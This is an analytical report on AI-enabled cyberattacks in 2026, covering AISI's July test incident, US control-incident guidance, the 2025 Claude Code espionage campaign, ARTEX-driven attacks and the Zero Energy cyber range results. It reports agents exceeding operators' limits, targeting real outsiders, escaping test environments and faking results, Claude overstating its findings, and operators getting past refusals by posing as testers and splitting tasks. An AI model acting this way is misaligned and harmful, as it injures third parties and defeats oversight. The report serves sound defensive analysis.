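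Outsiders examined OpenAI's July incident sooner. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

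The incident could also affect what AISI can test in future, because AISI relies on developers for access. Anthropic thanked the institute for its leadership in a statement quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Stricter terms could prevent another incident, but they could also leave governments knowing less about what a model can do.

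### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST (CAISI's parent agency), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The guidance is not limited to AI that is more intelligent than people.

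The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas it might be the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition excludes cases where a criminal tricks an agent into attacking someone, because the agencies treat that action as instructed. AISI's July incident fits the definition well because the task implied that the agents should not involve outsiders, although AISI had never told them so.

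Several of the practices address the same weaknesses that AISI had identified in its own test:

| Weakness in July | AISI's response | US practice |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Staff must justify access for each test | Limit agents to approved destinations where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| No live monitoring | Monitors that can flag or block actions during a run | Monitor for unexpected activity and test the monitors |
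| Unclear limits on internet use | Limit in advance what an agent could do beyond its task | State the task's scope and restrictions clearly |
| Faulty task instructions | Check that agents can solve the task by the intended route | Expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the set-up |

Under the guidance, operators should also preserve evidence after an alarm and, before restarting agents, check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask operators to report near-misses as well as incidents. An evaluator would therefore tell the government about a case like AISI's earlier security alert, which did no damage, so that others could learn from it before someone got hurt.

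Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly unfair, because NIST, NSA and CISA devote one practice to coordinating with affected parties and recommend a channel for outsiders to report problems. But the guidance is voluntary and is written for organisations that train, test or deploy agents. If a tester ignores it, a volunteer maintainer who receives suspicious code gets no new protection.

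### Did the test create the danger or expose it?

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) summed up the case against AISI by writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment, and the attack on the project would not have happened without the test.

AISI had already argued the opposite in its incident report, published the day before Willison's post, saying that its job is to find such behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. Mythos 5 was not on general release, so the discovery came before the public could use it, but after Anthropic had given selected defenders access in June.

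In their October experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in a simulation, where no real person could be hurt, so AISI could have observed it without the risk of testing on the open internet. But without the July incident, AISI might not have known what to simulate. A purely simulated result would also have been easier to dismiss, because a developer could have replied that the model knew nobody was at risk.

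Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts worry that sealing tests off completely will hide what models can do. But an evaluator can let agents download approved tools without letting them contact strangers. AISI was already using finer network controls in its other evaluations, and could have used them in July while keeping most of the realism it wanted.

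The criticism is therefore right about how AISI ran this test. It is a much weaker argument against government testing, because developers and their contractors made similar mistakes, and in some of their tests the models did get into real systems. If governments stopped testing, those private tests would continue, and fewer outsiders would be able to check their results.

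## AI-assisted attacks on firms and public services

Attackers were using AI agents against real organisations well before AISI's test went wrong. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic believed it was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention. By November 2026, security agencies in several countries were warning of attacks by much less skilled people using free software and cheap models.

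### The 2025 espionage campaign

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group got into about one target in six.

Human operators chose the targets. They got past Claude's trained refusals by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then surveyed networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators stepped in at a few points, for example to approve an exploit or decide which data to take.

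Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but does not say what unit it used to measure the work. Its report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Measured by time, Claude's share in these examples was therefore 86% to 99%. But the operators made the most important decisions in those few minutes, so a high share does not mean that Claude could have run the campaign alone.

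Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the work is probably imprecise. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and pattern of requests, which reached several operations per second at peak times. No person types that fast, so the evidence for automation is strong. But Anthropic sees only the work that passes through Claude. For example, if the AI did 85 of 100 visible units of work and the group did another 50 by hand elsewhere, the AI's true share would be 85 out of 150, or 57%.

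Outsiders can also check little of the report, because it names no victims and gives no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other security firms could look for in their own records. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since the report recommends AI for defence and Anthropic sells it. However, the company also admitted that spies had got past its safeguards, which is unlikely to help its sales.

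According to the report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic expected the most dangerous attackers to differ from the rest increasingly in the software they used around the model, which lets it link the stages of an attack. The 2025 group had to build its own, but a year later attackers could download software of this kind.

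### Free attack software in autumn 2026

ARTEX is an agentic offensive framework that a Chinese engineer published as open source. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one from an outside provider. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises an FBI alert of 13 November, which said attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Their targets included organisations in finance, energy, health care and manufacturing. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

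Accounts differ on the extent of another attack in the alert, which targeted customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The Vanguard USA reports that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 downstream customer environments. But the FBI's Dallas office, quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), mentioned only attempts to log in to that many. It is therefore safer to treat the figure as the number of environments targeted than as the number breached.

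The FBI also examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. Most of these copies used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The Flash models were capable and cheap, and they showed no observable guardrails when users described their work as penetration testing. These attacks therefore mainly show what people can do with cheap mid-tier models, and restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview could not have prevented them.

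ARTEX's developer, who denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, took down the original code on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. The security firm Infrawatch tracked 8,105 machines running ARTEX or similar frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers, the frameworks' original intended users.

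On 24 November the NCSC published its notice about the marked rise in such attacks since September. The US cybersecurity agency CISA followed on 30 November, saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA gave no total.

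On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers were using AI tools at various stages of intrusions, with limited human involvement. It had observed such campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The warning followed a series of breaches at US agencies, including an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants and background checks, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. The New York Times had reported that officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China of using ARTEX. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the allegation. How the CIA system was breached also remains unclear, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026).

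### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has unusually detailed figures because companies there must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives monthly counts from the country's data protection regulator:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
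| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The April to June figure is the total of 2,094 reports given in *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article, minus the reports for the later months. That total already exceeded the 1,256 reports for the whole previous fiscal year.

The daily rate of reports in October was five times September's, but the number of attacks may have risen by less. A single attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies, and each may have to file its own report. The regulator's figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The MM Research Institute, which counts incidents differently, found 193 in October, 2.4 times as many as in September.

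*Double Trouble* says that many of the attacks are "thought to be" AI-assisted but gives no number. The timing fits, since ARTEX was spreading that autumn. TRT Haber's *Financial Times*, a summary of that newspaper's reporting, cites an analyst at MST Financial who found that, relative to population, Japan had about half as many reported attacks as the US from January to September but 43% more in October. Attackers could use the same cheap tools against American firms, so something else must help explain why reports rose so much faster in Japan. Attackers may have singled the country out, or its firms may have had more weaknesses that the tools could find.

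### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion attempt on the night of Thursday 26 November and confirmed two days later that the attack was deliberate. The department took a range of services offline as a precaution, and several were still down that Saturday, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal.

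The evidence that attackers used AI against the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a statement by the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack enabled by AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. The government has not identified the tools or the attackers. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) rightly cautions against treating Burnham's assessment as a completed forensic finding. The department had found no evidence of customer data loss but was still investigating.

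The attack is confirmed, but its link to AI is probable rather than proven. It also shows that an attacker can disrupt a public service without stealing anything if the defenders have to switch systems off to investigate. Tests of AI models do not measure this disruption.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

Speed is the best-documented change. Research by the security company Elastic, which MeriTalk cites, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, though the figure may include attackers who did not use AI. The FBI's three-hour intrusions are more direct evidence. If the parts maker's only technician leaves at 6 p.m. and returns at 8 a.m., an intruder has 14 hours, enough for four such intrusions. Even a firm with staff on duty can be too slow. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX,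 Cairn and friends* (2026), said that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

Agents also let a group attack more organisations at once. The security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used AI agents in attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, according to ITPro. Anthropic's 2025 case involved only about 30 targets. The Vanguard USA reports that about 140 organisations were breached. If that figure describes the same campaign as CrowdStrike's, up to 70% of the targeted organisations were breached, although a breach may mean only access to one exposed machine.

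Because agents are persistent, they can examine things that a skilled person would not have thought worth the time, such as a company's forgotten web addresses or archived pages. Roth argues that being obscure no longer protects a firm.

Some attackers also run their AI at other people's expense. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on its decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole keys to paid AI services and used those services to search for more keys. Under the earlier formula, an attempt is profitable when *G* > *C* / *p*. Stolen keys remove most of the model's cost from *C*, leaving mainly the attackers' own time and equipment, so even very small gains can be worth pursuing.

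The weaknesses were old. Attackers mostly used default or leaked passwords, careless settings and poorly protected interfaces between programs, according to the NCSC's notice. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the NCSC distinguished these from known flaws that firms had failed to patch. A company could therefore install every patch immediately and still have its data stolen through a default password. The thousands of flaws that Project Glasswing found would have been mostly irrelevant to such attacks.

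For now, attackers may not need new flaws because so many old weaknesses remain, but that may not last. In late October, governments and companies rushed to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of websites, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

### Why incident counts cannot isolate AI's share

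The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 6% more than the 1,727 of the previous year. But the number that needed its support fell from 429 to 337, and the number it judged nationally significant fell from 204 to 80. The previous year's figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). These totals do not show a surge, but they exclude the autumn wave, which began in September.

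The fall from 204 to 80 is also doubtful. An incident is nationally significant if it seriously affects a large organisation or government, or poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services (Insurance Times, 2025). In April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency was handling four such incidents a week, a rate that had been fairly steady since October (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). Four a week from October to April is more than 100, compared with the 80 recorded for the whole year. The NCSC probably counted the two figures differently, so the fall is poor evidence that Britain became safer.

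Even consistent counts would not show what share of attacks involved AI. The four routes behind 88% of incidents at large organisations (public-facing applications, valid accounts, remote services and phishing) describe how an intruder got in, so a stolen password counts as misuse of a valid account whether a person or an AI agent entered it. Better detection also raises the number of reports. Enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service rose by 52% in a year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, so more firms may now learn of attacks they would once have missed.

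Knowing which attackers used AI would still not show how many attacks AI caused. Suppose attacks rise from 100 to 150 in a year, and 60 of the 150 involve AI. If those 60 attacks would have happened anyway, AI caused none of the increase. If none of them would have happened without AI, the total would have fallen from 100 to 90, so AI caused all of the increase.

Investigators use several kinds of evidence to infer that an attacker used AI. A model's developer can read the attacker's requests, as Anthropic did, but only those sent to its own models. Decoy systems such as Amazon's can capture records from the agents. Investigators can also examine an attacker's server, or find malware that calls a language model. ITPro cites LameHug, which used a model to generate attack commands and which Ukrainian authorities linked to the Russian group APT28.

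A victim often has only the speed and pattern of the activity to examine, which is weaker evidence because ordinary scripts are fast too. If, for example, a fifth of attacks used AI agents, and rapid bursts of activity occurred in 90% of those attacks and 30% of the others, an attack with such a burst would have a 43% chance of involving an agent (0.18 / 0.42). Evidence that the intruder adapted to unexpected obstacles would raise that chance. Investigators can also miss AI use, for instance when an attacker uses a model only to write a convincing email.

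None of the AI use that the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026). The NCSC's observations are less informative about the number of attacks.

### Energy, water, transport and health

Operators of essential services have many of the same weaknesses as other firms but find them harder to fix. ITPro notes that energy companies run old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. Older operational technology may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern security software. If a plant can install updates only during an annual shutdown, a newly published flaw stays unpatched for six months on average, more than twice VulnCheck's 80-day median for the first known attack.

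Public bodies have further reasons for delay. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, cites skills gaps, high costs and fragmented responsibilities. It also reports that funding decisions have typically favoured programmes with short-term, predictable returns, often at the expense of resilience.

Cyberattacks can have physical consequences because computers control electricity switching, sluice gates and dams. In December 2025 attackers targeted Poland's energy grid, and 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. The UK and EU governments blamed Russia's FSB security service. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, hackers manipulated refrigeration controls at French supermarkets in October 2026, heating some units to more than 50°C and forcing retailers to throw food away. Neither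 account attributes the attack to AI. The cases are evidence of what intruders can damage, and AI could make such intrusions more common.

In 2026, US water systems suffered attacks that reports linked to Iran. David Liebenberg of Cisco Talos, a security research group, described the psychological impact of even unsophisticated attacks that defenders quickly stop (Combs, 2026, *FBI working with private sector and US allies*). In health care, attackers can affect patients by targeting a supplier. The NCSC says a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which supplies the NHS, had a significant impact on citizens. Daily Sabah lists Transport for London among recent British victims of cyberattacks.

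States are a greater danger here than criminals. In June 2026, Horne said the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations over the previous year. About 75% had suspected links to states, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. Some intruders gain access now so they can cause disruption during a later conflict. CISA's Chris Butera, quoted in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* (2026), said actors affiliated with Beijing were doing this in operational technology. A lack of damage so far is therefore weak evidence that these systems are secure.

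### The NCSC's forecasts

In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing techniques. It thought sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to remain limited to attackers with resources such as high-quality training data. The 2025 espionage campaign fits most of this forecast, because a well-resourced state group carried it out with mostly ordinary tools. But the group did not need its own training data, since it could use a commercial model. By autumn 2026, after the forecast period had ended, people with little expertise were running complex attacks with ARTEX.

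The NCSC's May 2025 forecast, which runs to 2027, has held up better, because the attacks of autumn 2026 fit the predicted increase. The agency also expected a growing divide between organisations that could keep pace and those that could not. The recent attacks that exploited default passwords and careless settings are consistent with such a divide, but nobody appears to have measured it.

In autumn 2026 the NCSC published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. The agency uses the UK intelligence profession's probability yardstick, on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" roughly 80% to 90%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "unlikely" 25% to 35%. The table combines the assessment's main judgements with those in Horne's June lecture and in the agency's annual review, including *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

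| Judgement | NCSC's term |
|---|---|
| AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
| Attackers will use AI against known vulnerabilities in old infrastructure technology by 2028 | Highly likely |
| Russia and China will use AI more routinely in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations | Highly likely |
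| AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals | Unlikely |

RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the institute that hosted Horne's lecture, gives the second judgement as "likely", which would lower the probability to between 55% and 75%. However, RUSI's version refers to attacks "at scale", so it may be a more demanding prediction. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) expresses more certainty, stating without a probability that the UK is facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

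An 80% to 90% chance of at least one ransomware attack corresponds to an average of only 1.6 to 2.3 attacks over the whole period, if such attacks occur independently and at a steady rate. The forecast does not include an estimate of how much damage they would do. It may also be hard to check, because investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI to write malware.

Horne gave a more urgent warning on 3 November, when the annual review came out. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* quotes him as seeing "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "A real prospect" is not one of the yardstick's terms. The NCSC had probably already seen the increase that began in September, so the notice of 24 November supports the warning but does not independently test it. The next annual figures will cover the autumn increase,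 but they will be comparable with this year's only if the NCSC keeps the same definition of a nationally significant incident.

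## The December 2026 test on a hardened network

The attacks of autumn 2026 relied mostly on default passwords, careless settings and similar weaknesses, which a well-run company can remove. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range modelled on a much better-run company. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the simulated company's network in every run they completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a weakly defended range.

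Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as recommending basic security measures in April: regular updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. Zero Energy has many defences of this kind, so testing a stronger model on it gives some indication of how well they work.

### How the range works

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the security design. AISI spent five months designing the range, building it and making it secure enough for testing.

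The network has three parts, for corporate, management and research computers. Each is an Active Directory forest, a self-contained installation of Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. An intruder who takes over the corporate forest does not automatically control the research computers.

Staff sign in through one central system. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so an intruder who compromises their ordinary computer is less likely to capture a password that gives broad access. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes messages between machines harder to forge or read. Security software on each computer, called endpoint protection, is designed to block suspicious programs.

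The agent starts on a machine that can reach the network, but it has no login credentials. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research forest. To prove it has done so, it must produce the hash of the main administrator's password. A hash is the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password, and an intruder can sometimes use it in place of the password. AISI told the models the objective but gave them no hints.

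Earlier AISI ranges contained a deliberate route to the goal, which guaranteed that they were solvable but meant that an agent only had to find that route. Zero Energy has no such route. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review found no complete path to the objective, so nobody could be sure in advance that the range was solvable.

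AISI had wanted more realistic defences for some time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute's ranges were meant to include realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

After the July incident, AISI also ran Zero Energy without internet access. It monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

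### The results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI tested a pre-release version of that model from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched it.

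Both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour of running time, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. OpenAI released it only about two months after the older model, but its median time was 64% lower and its median cost 61% lower.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. The 50-million-token limit that AISI uses for its hardest puzzles would have stopped at least half of the runs before they succeeded.

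### Experiments during the attack

AISI was struck by the models' methods as well as their success rate. In a technical report quoted by Help Net Security, it describes them forming hypotheses about the hardened services and designing experiments to test them. The models also combined findings from different systems, and built tools or repaired broken ones. Their work drew on knowledge of cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals.

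When a technique failed, the Astra models could investigate why and use the answer to devise another approach, whereas an intruder following a known method would just move on to the next technique. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the models' work "original and experimental security research". Many defences aim to block known techniques, so they protect less well against an attacker who can do research during the attack.

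AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, but those ranges may not have required it, because an agent could reach the goal by following the planted route. The change is therefore probably due partly to the test and partly to the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is the best evidence that much of the change came from the models, since that model also had strong reason to experiment in Zero Energy.

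### How much 12 successes in 12 runs prove

A perfect record does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. If its true success rate on this range is *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*^12, assuming that the runs are independent. A model that succeeds 85% of the time would produce a perfect record about 14% of the time. To find the lowest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, set the chance to 5%:

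*p*^12 = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

The true rate is therefore at least about 78%, with 95% confidence. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes gives 76%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would lower that to 66%.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. That range allows for error in both directions, and the lower limit for GPT-6.2 Astra, calculated the same way, is 74%. Because the two ranges do not overlap, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the results, even though the Astra models faced the harder network.

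To show a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, AISI would need 299 runs without a failure. At $168 each, those runs would cost about $50,000, which a government could easily afford. But AISI would learn little that matters to firms, because all 299 runs would be on the same network.

A company that wants to know about its own network has only one test network, Zero Energy, to generalize from. Even if AISI had chosen it at random from all similarly hardened networks, which it did not, one success would show only that the model could take over at least 5% of them, again with 95% confidence. Testing the model once on each of a dozen different networks would reveal much more about companies in general than testing it a dozen times on the same one.

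### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI disabled OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do, though not what someone who bypassed the safeguards could do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request past GPT-6 Astra's refusals. But a whole attack needs many requests over many hours, which gives OpenAI more chances to detect it through monitoring. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. It says users need separate vetting to use GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин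 і $50*.

**Defenders.** The range had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, so the result is also too high for a company with a good security team, possibly by a lot. Suppose staff have a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. They would fail to stop a 42.6-hour attack about 1% of the time, a 15.4-hour attack about 20% of the time, and a 5.3-hour attack about 57% of the time. The 10% is invented, but the example shows why the newer model's speed may matter more than the money it saves.

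Avoiding detection is also where GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved least. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 52% of the company's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. A test with active defenders might therefore show a smaller gap between the two models than Zero Energy did.

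**Disabled protections and missing patches.** AISI turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well with the range's layers of simulated machines. The set included Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the computer. The software also lacked patches from September onwards, so it was at least ten weeks out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Both conditions made the attack easier than it would be at a company that keeps its protections on and its software up to date, but they were realistic for a company that does neither.

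Because of a configuration mistake, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. AISI said the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), so the results are poor evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

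The error also weakens the claim that the network had no easy way through, because AISI had accidentally left an opening. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed, so the mistake alone did not make the range easy. Real companies make configuration mistakes too, and AISI's review had missed this one. A firm with less expert help than AISI had from SpecterOps and the NCSC should expect to have mistakes it does not know about.

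Irregular's September assessment found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's result is compatible with this finding because Zero Energy was not fully hardened, given the missing protections and the mistake. Together, the results are consistent with a model that can defeat good defences if they have a gap but otherwise struggles, and few large companies can be confident that their defences have no gaps.

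**Size and type of network.** The range was small and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines. It had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a real company, so a real network could be easier to attack in these respects. But most organisations now rely on cloud services to check identities and provide security, and the test did not show how the models would deal with those. It is therefore unclear whether a real network would be easier or harder to attack than the range, and the answer probably differs from one company to another.

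The goal was also narrow. After gaining control, an extortionist would still have to find and copy valuable data or disrupt the business. Administrative access makes either much easier, so the narrow goal probably exaggerates the models' ability only slightly.

AISI might have gotten better performance from the models with better surrounding software, a larger budget or a person steering the agent, so it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The success rate on Zero Energy was already 100%, but such help could have made the attacks faster and cheaper, or let the models take over a harder network. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common way for criminals to use them.

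Most of these conditions favoured the models, so the 100% is a bad estimate of how often they would succeed against real companies. The word "floor" applies to what the models can do in a similar set-up, not to their success rate against real companies.

### The NCSC's reading

The NCSC took a similar view in a post published the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result "a significant step up in cyber-capability", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. He did not treat it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

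Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The agency also thought the simulated network was probably better defended than many real ones, according to UNIAN.

"Some share" is a cautious claim, since it would be true even if only a few networks were vulnerable. But even a small share could make attacks worthwhile for a criminal. At $168 per attempt and a 2% success rate, the model would cost only $8,400 per successful attack.

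Diario TI reports that Haigh also said such attacks would be detectable, but warned that detection helps only if defenders react in time. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could finish well within a night, while nobody was reading the alerts.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be. A model reaches the highest cyber level, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

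OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for that model. It now rates both Astra models Critical, and Constantin reports that AISI thinks its results support that rating.

Zero Energy is relevant mainly to the second definition. AISI gave the models a goal and no method, and they carried out their own research to reach it. The network was hardened, though imperfectly. The test fits "from start to finish" least well, because the set-up error let the models skip part of the work of getting in. It also covered only one target, while the definition refers to targets in the plural. The result is good evidence for OpenAI's rating, but it would be stronger if the models had also succeeded on several networks, starting from outside each one.

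The range provides little evidence on the first definition, which concerns many real systems. Results on exploit writing are more relevant but mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test based on known Chrome flaws. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. Neither score measures how well the model finds unknown flaws in critical systems such as a power company's.

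Despite the rating, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users in September, relying on safeguards to control the risk. The quality of those safeguards therefore matters more than the exact rating. AISI's test provides no evidence about it because AISI had turned the safeguards off.

### Why the range was solved at first use

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". But GPT-6 Astra came out in September, when AISI was probably still building the range.

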